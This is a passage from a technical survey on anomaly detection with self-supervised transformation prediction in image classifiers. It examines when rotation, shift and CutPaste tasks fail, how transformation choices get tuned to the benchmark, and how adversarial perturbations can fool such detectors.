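A less ambitious defence could use the same signal to reject suspicious images instead of repairing them. *Feature Squeezing* (2017), an early example, simplifies the image, for example by smoothing it or using fewer colour levels, and compares the classifier's answers before and after. The classifier should still recognise a horse in a photograph with fewer colours, but an attack that depends on exact pixel values may stop working. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) groups this method with detectors that randomly switch off parts of the network, because both check whether the classifier's answer changes too easily. *Towards Understanding and Harnessing the Effect of Image Transformation in Adversarial Detection* (2022) belongs to the same line of research.

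Rotated or flipped copies can serve the same purpose, using predictions from either the class head or the rotation head. Deng and colleagues' results show that the rotation head's accuracy also falls on noisy, blurred and foggy images, so a high rotation loss can't distinguish an attack from these corruptions. A detector that rejects every image with a high loss would also reject harmless photographs that the classifier could still label correctly.

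Adaptive attacks are a further difficulty. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) bypassed all ten detectors they examined. Many failed even against an attacker who didn't know which detector was in use. Carlini and Wagner concluded that the properties that researchers had believed to be intrinsic to adversarial examples were not.

Their ten detectors didn't include rotation prediction, but an attacker could approach it in a similar way. To defeat a detector that compares the classes of four rotated copies, the attacker would look for one change that gives all four the same wrong class $t$:

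$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon}\; -\sum_{r \in \{0,90,180,270\}} \log p\big(t \mid R_r(x+\delta)\big).$$

This is harder than fooling the classifier once, because the same pixels have to work at every angle. How much harder depends on the network and the attacker's budget. But the gradient is easy to compute, since a quarter turn only rearranges pixels. Hendrycks and colleagues already used a similar attack during training. If the defender chose the transformations at random, the attacker would have to average over many of them, which takes longer but is a standard technique.

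*A Few Large Shifts* (2025) compares the layers inside a network, instead of its answers to transformed copies of the input, to keep the extra computation small. This would address the amount of computation a method like SOAP needs, but it doesn't by itself defend against an adaptive attacker, who can add any differentiable measure of inconsistency to the loss and minimise it along with the probability of the correct class.

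## Images on which transformation prediction cannot work

Rotation prediction can detect anomalies or help undo attacks only if a network can recognise how the images were rotated. Shi and colleagues, who built the purifier SOAP, acknowledge that a rotation task "cannot work on a rotation-invariant dataset". In anomaly detection, a low normality score may mean that an image doesn't belong to the normal class, or only that it has no recognisable orientation.

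### Class membership or a recognisable orientation

In Golan and El-Yaniv's digit experiments, a network trained to recognise mirrored 8s was poor at detecting 3s (AUROC 0.646). Detection was much better when the two digits were swapped (0.957), or when the network was trained to recognise a 7-pixel shift instead of mirroring (0.919).

The training loss explains the poor result with mirrored 8s. For an image $x$ and its mirrored copy $F(x)$, it is

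$$L(x) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\log p(\text{original} \mid x) + \log p(\text{mirrored} \mid F(x))\big].$$

If an 8 is perfectly symmetric, its mirror image $F(x)$ is identical to $x$, so the network must give both the same prediction. If it gives "original" a probability of $p$, it gives "mirrored" $1-p$, and the loss is $-\tfrac{1}{2}[\log p + \log(1-p)]$. This is lowest at $p = \tfrac{1}{2}$, where it equals about 0.69, so training teaches the network to give both answers equal probability.

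The average probability of the correct answers is also always $\tfrac{1}{2}(p + 1 - p) = 50\%$, whatever the network has learned. For a perfectly round object and four rotations, it is always 25%. An anomaly then gets a higher score than the normal images if the network can recognise its transformations. Real handwritten 8s are slightly lopsided, which may be why the AUROC was somewhat better than chance.

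The AUROC of 0.957 with the digits swapped may be due as much to the symmetry of the 8 as to its absence from the training data. A network trained on 3s can't predict whether an 8 is mirrored, but neither could one trained on thousands of 8s. The experiment with shifts is better evidence that the score measures class membership, because the detector still separated the two digits even though a shift should be as easy to recognise in a 3 as in an 8.

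Results on photographs are more mixed. The loss covers only normal images, so nothing in training discourages the network from confidently and correctly predicting the transformation of an anomaly with an obvious upright pose. The CIFAR-10 network of Reiss and colleagues identified the rotation of about half of the anomalies. It also identified the horizontal shift of 67.9% of them, where chance is about 33%. It could evidently orient many objects it had never seen, though it did much better on normal images.

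In a broader test, Tack and colleagues trained a rotation predictor on 30 ImageNet classes without class labels, then evaluated it on eight other collections. The table compares it with a classifier trained on the same classes with labels and scored by its maximum softmax probability.

| Anomalies | Rotation prediction | Labelled classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Textures | 89.9% | 90.1% |
| Flowers | 87.2% | 89.7% |
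| Dog breeds | 77.2% | 96.7% |
| Bird species | 76.5% | 88.0% |
| Food | 72.7% | 79.8% |
| Assorted objects (Caltech-256) | 70.9% | 90.6% |
| Cat and dog breeds | 70.0% | 95.0% |
| Scenes (Places365) | 52.6% | 90.5% |

Rotation prediction did best on textures and flowers, which often have no clear top, and worst on scenes, where the sky or ceiling usually shows which way is up. The labelled classifier reached 90.5% on scenes, so they weren't hard to distinguish from the normal images. Food fits the pattern less well, because a plate photographed from above has no top either, but the labelled classifier did worst on food. On these photographs, the rotation score seems to measure in large part whether an image has a recognisable orientation.

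### Varied normal classes

Transformation prediction can also fail when the normal class is too varied. Golan and El-Yaniv used each of the 20 CIFAR-100 superclasses, which combine five kinds of object or animal, as the normal class. Their detector scored 93.8% on trees and 92.1% on people, but only 65.0% on insects, 59.1% on household electrical devices and 58.0% on non-insect invertebrates such as crabs, snails and worms. A one-class SVM on raw pixels scored higher on these invertebrates, at 65.0%.

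The precision-recall results for the same group are even worse. Only one test image in 20 was normal, so random guessing would give an area under the curve of about 5%. The detector reached 6.7% and the SVM 12.6%.

Golan and El-Yaniv attribute the weak results to diversity within the normal class. That can't be the whole explanation, because the detector scored 90.7% on a vehicle group that combines bicycles, buses, motorcycles, pickup trucks and trains. These vehicles look quite different, but they all stand on wheels. Worms, beetles and telephones can lie at almost any angle, and people often photograph them from above. Diversity probably does more harm when the images also lack a common orientation.

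Varied training images can also cause the opposite problem, by making the network too good at predicting transformations. In *Deep Nearest Neighbor Anomaly Detection*, Bergman, Cohen and Hoshen (2020) treated every class except one as normal and gave the detector no class labels. Golan and El-Yaniv's method scored 61.7% on CIFAR-10 and 57.3% on the CIFAR-100 superclasses, while the nearest-neighbour distance between ImageNet features scored 71.7% and 71.0%. Bergman and colleagues suggest that a network trained on varied images learns to recognise transformations even on the class it hasn't seen, so its errors no longer help detect that class.

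You can tell which of these problems a detector has from the network's accuracy at predicting transformations, but not from a low AUROC alone. The network hasn't learned the task if its accuracy is low even on normal images, and it has learned the task too generally if its accuracy is high on both normal images and anomalies.

### Images without a fixed orientation

Some images have no right way up. Ships, chimneys and storage tanks photographed from above can appear at any angle, as can white blood cells under a microscope. Bergman and colleagues tested the detector with rotation and shift heads on both aerial and microscope images.

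| Normal data | Rotation and shift heads | Nearest neighbours, ImageNet features |
|---|---|---|
| Objects seen from the air (DIOR) | 83.2% | 92.2% |
| White blood cells | 60.5% | 82.9% |

The detector was close to chance on the blood cells but did fairly well on the aerial images. Bergman and colleagues point out that the aerial objects are centred in the frame, so predicting shifts is still a meaningful task even when predicting rotations isn't.

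These figures are rough, since the same type of detector scored lower on both collections in the later tests by Reiss and colleagues. The cell collection is also tiny, with about 60 training images and 60 test images per experiment. Orientation alone doesn't explain the gap in the table, since ImageNet features also did better on most photographs that do have a top. Some medical images, such as chest X-rays, don't have this problem because they have a clear top and bottom.

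Even if the normal class has a clear orientation, a change of camera angle can cause false alarms. Suppose a network assigns a probability of 97% to the correct rotation of an upright dog and 1% to each of the other three. The rotation loss is then about 0.03. If the photographer holds the camera sideways, the image is already turned by 90 degrees, so the network's predictions are all off by 90 degrees and the loss rises to $-\ln 0.01 \approx 4.6$. The detector will flag the photograph, although it shows an ordinary dog.

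Making a detector ignore orientation solves the problem for blood cells, but in a factory, sensitivity to orientation can be useful. MVTec AD, a standard collection of photographs for testing defect detectors, includes transistors that should always sit at the same angle, so a rotated one is defective. *SubspaceAD* (2026) describes a detector that learns what is normal from the features of a few intact examples. When these examples included randomly rotated copies, the detector learned to accept rotated transistors and missed the defect.

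### Small defects in manufactured parts

Most factory defects don't change an object's orientation. A scratched bottle or a cracked capsule keeps its overall shape, so a network can predict its rotation without using the damage. *CutPaste* (Li, Sohn and colleagues, 2021) suggests that a network trained to predict rotations and shifts learns about whole objects but much less about regularity, such as an unbroken surface or a repeating pattern.

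They tested this on all of MVTec AD, which covers ten kinds of object and five kinds of material, with between 60 and 391 intact examples of each for training. They trained a network to predict rotations, then discarded its predictions and fitted a bell-shaped distribution to its features $f(x)$ on intact examples. The anomaly score is

$$A(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(f(x)-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (f(x)-\mu),$$

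where $\mu$ is the average feature vector and $\Sigma$ describes how the features vary together. The score is high if the features are far from the average in a direction in which intact examples vary little.

As an alternative to rotation, they designed a task that creates small irregularities. The program cuts a rectangle out of a normal image, may rotate it or change its colours slightly, and pastes it somewhere else in the same image. The network learns to tell altered images from untouched ones. With $g$ for the network, $\mathrm{CE}$ for the cross-entropy loss and $\mathrm{CP}(x)$ for the altered image, the loss is

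$$L = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{CE}(g(x), 0) + \mathrm{CE}(g(\mathrm{CP}(x)), 1)\big].$$

A second version pastes a long, thin strip that resembles a scratch. The best results came from training the network to distinguish three classes: untouched images, images with a pasted rectangle and images with a pasted strip. The table shows the AUROC for some of the products.

| Product | Rotation | CutPaste, three classes |
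|---|---|---|
| Carpet | 29.7% | 93.1% |
| Screws | 35.8% | 86.3% |
| Leather | 55.2% | 100.0% |
| Capsules | 71.8% | 96.2% |
| Transistors | 88.9% | 95.5% |
| Bottles | 95.0% | 98.3% |
| Wood | 95.8% | 98.6% |
| Toothbrushes | 99.1% | 98.3% |
| Mean of all 15 products | 73.1% | 95.2% |

Rotation prediction was worse than guessing on carpet, where a damaged piece got a lower anomaly score than an intact one in about 70% of pairs. It also did poorly on screws, which Li and colleagues attribute partly to the screws lying at different angles in the photographs. Orientation doesn't explain all the results, however. Rotation prediction did poorly on capsules, which all lie the same way, but well on bottles, which look like circles because the camera is directly above them. Reflections from the lighting may have helped the network with the bottles.

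This detector used only the network's features, so better scoring of the rotation predictions wouldn't obviously help. Reiss and colleagues used the predictions of a network with rotation and shift heads, and got an even lower average of 65.5% on MVTec AD. A one-class SVM scored 70.8%.

The average AUROC also depended on how the program filled the altered rectangle. It was 71.3% with plain grey, 76.1% with a random colour and 90.9% with a piece of the same image. A grey rectangle is easy to spot, so the network can solve the task without learning much about the product. Jézéquel and colleagues see this danger in easy tasks.

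The pasted pieces don't need to look exactly like real defects. When Li and colleagues plotted the network's features in two dimensions, the altered images hardly overlapped with images of real defects, but both were separate from images of intact products. The network had apparently learned to detect several kinds of irregularities.

### New objects in familiar surroundings

An anomaly can also have the same pose and background as the normal images and differ only in the object it shows. Ahmed and Courville (2019), in *Detecting semantic anomalies*, argue that these anomalies matter most in practice. For example, a nature-monitoring program should flag an unknown species, but not a known species photographed with a different camera. They criticise tests that use house numbers or scenery as anomalies for an object classifier, because simple image statistics may be enough to distinguish these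 images from the normal ones.

Rotation prediction has a particular weakness here. The deer and horse example of Reiss and colleagues shows how a network can learn to use the sky rather than antlers, and they also describe the problem in terms of information. Let $A$ be the angle, $G$ the general cues that normal images share with anomalies, such as the sky, and $S$ the features specific to the normal class. The specific features can help to predict the angle by at most

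$$I(A;S \mid G) = H(A \mid G) - H(A \mid G,S) \le H(A \mid G).$$

If the sky alone lets the network give the correct angle a probability of 99%, the remaining uncertainty $H(A \mid G)$ is about 0.07, compared with 1.39 for a pure guess. Learning about antlers can then improve the predictions only slightly, so training does little to encourage it. The network will also predict the angle almost as well for a horse under the same sky.

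Ahmed and Courville measured how much rotation prediction helps detect anomalies of this kind. They trained a classifier on all but one class, treated the missing class as the anomaly, and repeated this for every class. They used CIFAR-10, the similar STL-10 dataset, and five groups of closely related ImageNet classes, such as twelve breeds of hound.

Their measure is average precision,

$$\mathrm{AP} = \sum_k P_k\,(R_k - R_{k-1}),$$

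where $R_k$ is the share of all anomalies that the detector has caught at threshold $k$, and $P_k$ is the share of flagged images that really are anomalies. For a random detector, it equals the share of anomalies in the test set. The anomaly score was the classifier's maximum softmax probability, both with and without a rotation head during training.

| Classes | Random detector | Ordinary classifier | With rotation head |
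|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10.0% | 34.9% | 40.2% |
| STL-10 | 10.0% | 21.1% | 24.4% |
| Hounds | 8.3% | 23.9% | 24.7% |
| Cars | 10.0% | 21.5% | 21.7% |
| Snakes | 11.1% | 18.6% | 20.2% |
| Spiders | 16.7% | 21.2% | 22.9% |
| Fungi | 16.7% | 42.6% | 44.2% |

The rotation head clearly helped on CIFAR-10 and STL-10, where the classes are as different as ships and dogs. The largest gain was for cats, from 38.1% to 53.1%. On closely related classes, such as breeds of hound or models of car, the gains were only 0.2 to 1.7 points, and results often varied by about as much between runs. A network can orient a new breed or model using what it has learned from the others, because all hounds stand on four legs and all cars on four wheels.

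Hendrycks and colleagues claim that such tasks greatly help with near anomalies. This claim therefore holds better for different classes in the same collection than for different species or models. However, Ahmed and Courville didn't use the rotation loss as a score, so their results show only how rotation prediction during training affects the classifier's confidence.

Another auxiliary task, contrastive predictive coding, did somewhat better on cars. It trains a network to predict the features of some patches of an image from other patches. It raised average precision on cars from 19.9% to 22.2%, although the network was smaller and started from a lower precision. Such a task may do more to train the network on details that don't affect an object's orientation.

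### Tables of numbers

A bank transaction or a patient record has no upright orientation, and the order of its columns is usually arbitrary. A program can still rotate such a record mathematically by treating its $d$ numbers as a point $x$ in $d$-dimensional space and multiplying $x$ by a matrix $Q$ that preserves distances. The network then has to identify which of several matrices the program used.

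Whether the network can recognise a rotation depends on the shape of the cloud of normal points. If the points follow a bell-shaped distribution centred on zero with covariance matrix $\Sigma$, rotating them by a matrix $Q$ changes the covariance to $Q\Sigma Q^\top$. A long, narrow cloud looks different after rotation. But if the cloud is perfectly round, $\Sigma$ is a multiple of the identity matrix and rotation leaves it unchanged, so the network can only guess, as with a symmetric 8.

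The bigger problem is that predicting rotations doesn't seem to produce better features. In *Understanding the limitations of self-supervised learning for tabular anomaly detection*, Mai, Davies and Griffin (2023) compared several auxiliary tasks on 26 tabular datasets, including recognising rotations, recognising how columns had been reordered, and masking tasks such as filling in replaced values. After training, they discarded the output layer and applied standard anomaly detectors to the features. None of the tasks beat a nearest-neighbour detector on the original data, although rotation, reordering and one of the masking tasks did better than contrastive learning and reconstruction.

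Using features from rotation prediction can make a detector worse, as happened on a dataset of network connections. The dataset has over 567,000 records of three numbers each, and 0.4% of the records are attacks. Detectors applied to the original numbers had a median AUROC of 99.7%. With the rotation-prediction features, the nearest-neighbour detector fell to 71.8%, while other detectors, including an isolation forest, stayed at about 99%. A simple classifier trained on labelled attacks could also separate attacks from ordinary connections using the same features.

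The network had therefore kept the information about attacks but made it harder to detect using distances. It had turned three numbers into 192, and most of the added directions were unrelated to attacks. Mai and colleagues tested this explanation by removing the directions in which the features varied most. Removing the top 10% gave most of the improvement, but the best detector on the learned features still did worse than nearest neighbours on the original numbers.

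Mai and colleagues found exceptions when they created artificial anomalies of a single type. Learned features could work better than the original numbers when anomalies differed only from their immediate neighbours, or when they broke the usual relationship between columns. For example, if height and weight normally rise together, a record of a very tall person with a very low weight breaks that relationship.

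These tests scored the features rather than the transformation predictions that GOAD uses. An earlier comparison that Mai and colleagues cite ran GOAD's full method on tables, and nearest neighbours on the original numbers did better there too.

### Changing the task to suit the data

Supporters of transformation prediction can reply that most of these failures come from the particular transformation used. Golan and El-Yaniv restored good results on the 8s by replacing mirroring with a shift. Tack and colleagues used photographs of textures as the normal data and textile images as the anomalies. Treating rotated copies as different images in contrastive training made detection worse, but doing the same with copies that had random noise added made it better. They conclude that the best transformation depends on the dataset.

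*PatchRot* (2022) trains a network to predict the rotation of individual patches as well as of the full image. A 0 or an 8 looks much the same upside down, but a patch containing part of its outline usually doesn't. The resulting features were much better for classifying handwritten digits and house numbers than features from whole-image rotation. However, this doesn't show that rotating patches would also help to detect anomalies.

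The reply is convincing for defects, where CutPaste raised the average AUROC from rotation prediction's 73.1% to 95.2%. But when Li and colleagues tried CutPaste on CIFAR-10 with one normal class, it reached only 69.4%, compared with 91.3% for rotation prediction.

The need to change the task therefore shows that success at predicting transformations isn't a general measure of whether an image belongs to the normal class. It reflects only the differences that the chosen task makes the network notice. Li and colleagues designed their pasted pieces to roughly approximate real defects, and they compare them to the stand-in anomalies of outlier exposure. A screw manufacturer can design a task this way because scratches and cracks are predictable. It is harder to design one for detecting objects that nobody has thought of, and Golan and El-Yaniv suggested that choosing the best transformations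 might require some prior knowledge of the anomalies.

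## Whether success depends on choosing transformations to suit the test

Researchers who test detectors on CIFAR-10 know what the anomalies are and can measure which transformations detect them best. If they choose transformations this way, their published scores are higher than a user without examples of anomalies should expect.

### The transformations that Golan and El-Yaniv dropped

Golan and El-Yaniv call their set of transformations a hyperparameter, a setting chosen before training. Early on, they also tried blur, sharpening and gamma correction, which brightens or darkens the middle tones of an image. These lowered performance, so Golan and El-Yaniv dropped them. They suspect that such operations can remove important features, which flips, shifts and rotations mostly preserve.

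They don't say which images they used for these early tests or how far performance fell. But measuring a detector's performance requires anomalies, so their choice of transformations probably drew on some knowledge of what the detector would have to find. In their favour, they used the same 72 transformations for all four collections in their main comparison.

That fixed set does much worse on some other collections. *Universal Novelty Detection Through Adaptive Contrastive Learning* (Mirzaei, Nafez and colleagues, 2024) compares detectors on ten collections. Golan and El-Yaniv's detector, which reached 86.0% on CIFAR-10, scores 66.4% on the factory photographs of MVTec AD and 51.8% on head scans in which the anomalies are haemorrhages. Detectors that don't predict transformations can be just as specialised. PatchCore, which compares small patches of an image using pretrained features, scores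 99.6% on MVTec AD but only 67.2% on CIFAR-10.

### Matching the transformation to the anomaly

Yoo, Zhao and Akoglu (2022), in *Data Augmentation is a Hyperparameter*, accuse the field of "cherry-picking" such settings and creating an illusion of progress. They tested 13 transformations on 420 detection tasks. In 360 tasks, one class was normal and another class from the same collection was the anomaly. For the other 60, they made the anomalies by erasing a patch of a normal image, flipping the image top to bottom or inverting its colours. This let them check whether a detector did best when trained with the same operation that had produced the anomalies.

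They used three detectors. One predicts which transformation was applied to an image and scores the image by the probabilities it assigns to the correct transformations. Another, a denoising autoencoder, learns to restore the original image from a transformed copy. The third, DeepSAD, keeps the features of normal images close to a central point and pushes those of transformed copies away from it. The table shows the AUROC of the transformation predictor on CIFAR-10 images.

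| Transformation in training | Erased patch | Flipped image | Inverted colours | Different class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erased patch | 79.7% | 50.3% | 50.8% | 50.5% |
| Vertical flip | 63.9% | 95.9% | 83.6% | 78.0% |
| Inverted colours | 64.5% | 71.7% | 99.4% | 75.3% |
| Flips, shifts and rotations | 76.0% | 94.4% | 88.1% | 86.3% |

For all three artificial anomalies, the matching transformation worked best. Suppose a network has learned to tell upright cars from flipped ones and gives the correct answer a probability of 95%. The detector adds the network's probabilities for the untouched image and a flipped copy, so a normal car scores 1.90. If the car is already upside down, the untouched image looks flipped and the flipped copy looks upright, so the network gives each correct answer only 5% and the sum is 0.10. A network trained to recognise erased patches can detect a black patch on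 an upside-down car as easily as on an upright one, so its score hardly changes. Its AUROC on flipped images was 50.3%, about the same as guessing.

The matched tests are almost circular, because the anomalies look just like the transformed copies from training. Yoo and colleagues acknowledge that their finding may seem obvious. Their evidence that a poor choice can do harm is more informative. When the anomalies had an erased patch, training with nine of the 13 transformations made the autoencoder significantly worse at detecting them than training with none. Only three transformations helped, and all three alter just part of the image. Patch size also mattered. The anomalies' patches averaged 19% of the image's width. Training with patches up to 40% of the width improved detection, but patches of 60% or more made it worse.

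The choice of transformation also affects which anomalies a detector misses. With airplanes as the normal class, training DeepSAD on rotated copies improved its average AUROC and made it better at detecting birds, frogs and deer, but worse at detecting cars and trucks.

The results for anomalies from a different class are more favourable to Golan and El-Yaniv. Over the 360 pairs of classes, flips and rotations helped the autoencoder and DeepSAD most, and the autoencoder's results stayed nearly the same across 16 configurations. Someone who expects unfamiliar kinds of objects therefore has good reason to choose geometric transformations without further tuning. A user who didn't know what kind of anomaly to expect and picked one of the table's four options at random would get an average AUROC of 72.5% on different classes, almost 14 points below the best option.

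Yoo and colleagues also object when researchers make different choices for different tests. For example, studies of outlier exposure took their stand-in anomalies from 80 Million Tiny Images for tests on CIFAR-10, but from a larger version of ImageNet for tests on ImageNet.

### Learning the transformations

One response is to have the network learn its own transformations. Qiu and colleagues did this for time series and tables in a method called NeuTraL AD. To keep the learned transformations from replacing every input with a fixed pattern, their loss requires each transformed copy $x_k$ to stay similar to the original $x$ but differ from the other copies:

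$$L(x) = -(\log p_1 + \dots + \log p_K), \qquad p_k=\frac{e^{s_k/\tau}}{e^{s_k/\tau}+\sum_{j\ne k}e^{s_{kj}/\tau}}.$$

Here $s_k$ is the cosine similarity between the features of $x_k$ and $x$, and $s_{kj}$ is the same measure for $x_k$ and another copy $x_j$. If all $K=12$ transformations returned the input unchanged, every $p_k$ would be 1/12. These values rise only if the transformations produce copies that differ from one another but still resemble the original. Qiu and colleagues prove that neither unchanged copies nor fixed patterns minimise the loss. After training, the same loss serves as the anomaly score.

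NeuTraL AD did better than a predictor of hand-made transformations on four of five time-series datasets. On movement data that included imitated epileptic seizures, it had an AUROC of 92.6%, compared with 80.4% for the predictor. On recordings of racket sports, the predictor did slightly better, at 87.7% compared with 86.5%.

The method still requires people to make some choices, such as how many transformations to use and how each one alters the data. Qiu and colleagues chose the form of the transformations using 10% of the test set, which gave them some information about the anomalies. This probably made little difference, since the form hardly affected their results on two collections once there were enough transformations. A bigger limitation for image detection is that they tested no images and didn't expect the method to help with them, because good hand-made transformations already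 exist.

*NeuCoReClass AD* (2025) continues in this direction for time series, using learned transformations because hand-made ones require expert knowledge and may transfer poorly to other problems.

### Choosing from normal images alone

Another response is to keep a list of hand-made transformations and choose among them by a fixed rule. Tack and colleagues did this with OOD-ness, which requires no real anomalies. Mirzaei and colleagues automated a similar idea. Their program transforms all the normal images in one way, extracts features with a pretrained network and reduces each image's features to a single number. It then compares the distribution $P$ of these numbers for the original images with the distribution $Q_k$ for the transformed ones:

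$$j_k = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q_k) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q_k\,\|\,P), \qquad w_k = \frac{e^{j_k}}{\sum_m e^{j_m}}.$$

The two Kullback-Leibler divergences are large if the transformation changes the features a lot, and $w_k$ determines how often training uses that transformation. With only two candidates, with divergences of 3 and 1, training would use them 88% and 12% of the time. Rotating a bottle photographed from above hardly changes it, so rotation should get a low weight for bottles and a higher one for cars. The network learns to distinguish normal images from transformed ones, but it doesn't have to identify which transformation was applied.

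The table shows the AUROC of Mirzaei and colleagues' detector with different transformations. All the networks started from training on ImageNet.

| Transformation in training | Handwritten digits | CIFAR-10 | MVTec AD |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.7% | 91.4% | 59.4% |
| Rotation | 98.5% | 87.9% | 64.3% |
| CutPaste | 98.6% | 83.9% | 95.0% |
| Automatic choice | 99.0% | 96.9% | 95.9% |

The automatic choice did best on all three collections without any labelled anomalies, while neither rotation nor CutPaste worked well on both CIFAR-10 and MVTec AD. These results are the best evidence that a detector can do well on very different images without someone choosing new transformations for each collection. But people still chose the candidate transformations, using operations that had proved harmful in earlier SimCLR experiments when training treated the altered copy as the same image as the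 original.

A rule that chooses transformations using only normal images also can't account for which anomalies a user wants to find, however well it is designed. Suppose two users have the same photographs of intact cars, but one wants to find trucks and the other scratches. The rule would choose the same transformations for both, although the first user probably needs rotations and the second needs small local changes. In the CIFAR-10 results of Yoo and colleagues, the best transformation likewise changed with the anomalies while the normal images stayed the same.

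Artificial anomalies can also help to choose between finished detectors. *Model Selection of Anomaly Detectors in the Absence of Labeled Validation Data* (2023) makes them from a small set of normal images, with CutPaste or with a diffusion model that blends images, and selects the detector that is best at finding them. The user still has to choose how to make the anomalies, and a set made with CutPaste will presumably favour detectors of local defects.

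### Tuning on unlabelled data that contains anomalies

The two car owners could get different answers if each had some unlabelled photographs that included the anomalies they wanted to find. Yoo, Zhao and Akoglu (2023), in *End-to-End Augmentation Hyperparameter Tuning for Self-Supervised Anomaly Detection*, use such photographs to adjust a transformation during training. Their method, ST-SSAD, trains a network to separate normal images from transformed copies. It then changes the transformation, for example its angle, so that normal and transformed images together resemble the unlabelled set more closely. After rescaling the features to a standard spread, it minimises

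$$L_{\mathrm{val}} = \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(\|z_i-\mu_{\mathrm{trn}}\| + \|z_i-\mu_{\mathrm{aug}}\|\big),$$

where $z_i$ are the features of the $N$ unlabelled images, and $\mu_{\mathrm{trn}}$ and $\mu_{\mathrm{aug}}$ are the average features of the normal and transformed training images.

Suppose each image has one feature, equal to 0 for normal images and 2 for anomalies, and half of the unlabelled images are anomalies. The loss after rescaling is 1 if the transformed copies also have a value of 2, and about 1.41 if they have a value of −2. Comparing the losses therefore identifies the second transformation as a worse match without using labels for the anomalies.

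ST-SSAD learned settings close to the true size and shape of each of 25 kinds of artificial carpet defect, even though the normal images were always the same. It also learned rotation angles for 18 tasks with house-number digits, where its AUROC averaged 80.6%, compared with 71.4% for the better of two detectors with random angles. Its highest AUROC was 94.4%, with 6s as the normal class and 9s as the anomalies, which makes sense because a 6 turned upside down looks like a 9.

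The results on 23 kinds of factory defect were less convincing. ST-SSAD's AUROC averaged 72.2%, compared with 68.4% for the same kind of transformation with random settings, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. Yoo and colleagues had chosen the type of transformation in advance, using rotation for digits and a smooth dark spot for defects. ST-SSAD could change the spot's size and shape but couldn't brighten it to imitate oil on a tile. On carpets with metal contamination, the AUROC was only 7.6%, so the detector almost always ranked damaged carpets as more normal than intact ones.

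ST-SSAD thus still needs examples of anomalies, though they don't have to be labelled. A factory with a backlog of unsorted photographs may have enough defects among them to tune on, but someone waiting for the first case of an unknown fault has none. An earlier method with the same aim, *DSV* (2023), compares trained detectors instead of adjusting one during training. *TSA on AutoPilot*, by Deforce, Lee and colleagues, extends self-tuning to time series.

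### Whether the gap has narrowed

Many researchers still use test results to choose settings. Li, Wang and van Leeuwen (2026), in *Towards Automated Self-Supervised Learning for Truly Unsupervised Graph Anomaly Detection*, report that many recent studies of anomalies in networks of linked data used labels to select hyperparameters. Klüttermann, Gupta and Müller (2025), in *Evaluating Anomaly Detection Algorithms*, criticize a similar practice in anomaly detection generally and warn that it inflates results.

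In image detection, *DictAS* (2025) compares four types of transformation and makes geometric changes with hidden patches the default because they scored best. *HomographyAD* (2025) reports that at least one combination of transformations beat an ordinary ImageNet network for each class it tested, but a user without labelled anomalies couldn't tell which combination to use. Such choices are easier to defend if the user knows which anomalies to expect. *ProtoX-AD* (2026) openly designs transformations to imitate known anomalies, such as the pattern that a leak produces in a time series.

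Some newer methods avoid labels. *DuoAD* (2026) uses unlabelled photographs to decide which geometric transformations leave an image normal, then adds copies transformed in those ways to a memory bank of normal examples. This could prevent mistakes such as accepting rotated transistors as normal, but it doesn't help with choosing a transformation that imitates anomalies.

Wilkinghoff and Tan (2026), in *Anomaly-Free Self-Optimization via AUC Bounds*, measured how much a user loses by having no labelled anomalies, though for recordings of machines instead of images. They had 208 candidate detectors, built from four pretrained audio networks and 52 ways of summarising each network's features over time. Their method combines the anomaly scores of all the candidates and adjusts the weights to minimise

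$$B = 1 + \frac{\mathrm{Var}[z_{\mathrm{in}}]+\mathrm{Var}[z_{\mathrm{out}}]}{(\mathbb{E}[z_{\mathrm{out}}]-\mathbb{E}[z_{\mathrm{in}}])^2},$$

where $z_{\mathrm{in}}$ are the scores of normal recordings and $z_{\mathrm{out}}$ those of artificial anomalies, made by mixing features from different normal recordings. If anomalies score higher on average, the AUROC is at least $1/B$. With variances of 1 and averages 2 apart, for example, $B$ is 1.5 and the AUROC is at least 67%. The guarantee covers only the artificial anomalies, and Wilkinghoff and Tan call a mismatch with real ones unavoidable.

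The table compares ways of choosing or combining the candidates. Each figure is an average benchmark score based on several AUROC measures, and the columns show three ways of computing distances between recordings.

| Choice of detector | Plain distance | Adjusted for density | Adjusted for density and variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best one, chosen with labelled anomalies | 65.5% | 68.4% | 68.8% |
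| One chosen at random | 58.9% | 60.9% | 61.6% |
| All, with equal weights | 59.7% | 63.6% | 64.1% |
| All, with tuned weights | 61.1% | 64.4% | 64.9% |

In this test, tuning without real anomalies closed between a third and almost half of the gap between choosing a candidate at random and choosing the best one. With either adjustment, most of that improvement came from averaging all the candidates. None of these studies from 2025 and 2026 measures the same gap for a network that predicts image rotations.

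## Whether an attacker can make an anomaly look normal

Even when a detector uses well-chosen transformations, an attacker can alter images to give them misleading anomaly scores, much as an attacker would alter them to make a classifier assign the wrong label. A slightly altered photograph of a cracked capsule might pass inspection, or altered photographs of intact capsules might set off so many alarms that the staff stop checking the alarms.

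PGD needs little adjustment for this purpose. Mirzaei, Nafez and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Negative Pairs for Robust Industrial Anomaly Detection*, replace the classification loss with the anomaly score $A$:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + y\,\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x A(x^t))\big),$$

where $y$ is 1 for a normal image and −1 for an anomaly. Each step raises the scores of normal images and lowers those of anomalies.

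### Attacking many copies at once

If a detector applies $K$ transformations and uses the average loss as its anomaly score, an attack on an anomaly solves

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon}\; -\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} \log p\big(i \mid T_i(x+\delta)\big).$$

An attacker can attack all 72 copies at once, because they come from the same altered image and pass through the same network. The attacker adds up the gradients from all the copies and runs a single minimisation, which takes 72 times as much computation per step as attacking one copy. The same attack applies to Golan and El-Yaniv's Dirichlet score, which is a weighted sum of the same kind of logarithms.

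Rotations may even help the attacker, because the change $\delta$ rotates with the image: $R_r(x+\delta) = R_r(x) + R_r(\delta)$. Suppose a network has learned that a bright strip along one edge is usually sky. If the attacker adds a faint bright strip to the top of an anomaly, the strip moves to the side when the image is rotated by 90 degrees and to the bottom when it is rotated by 180, so it helps the network predict the correct rotation for every copy. Real adversarial changes rarely look so meaningful, but they can work the same way.

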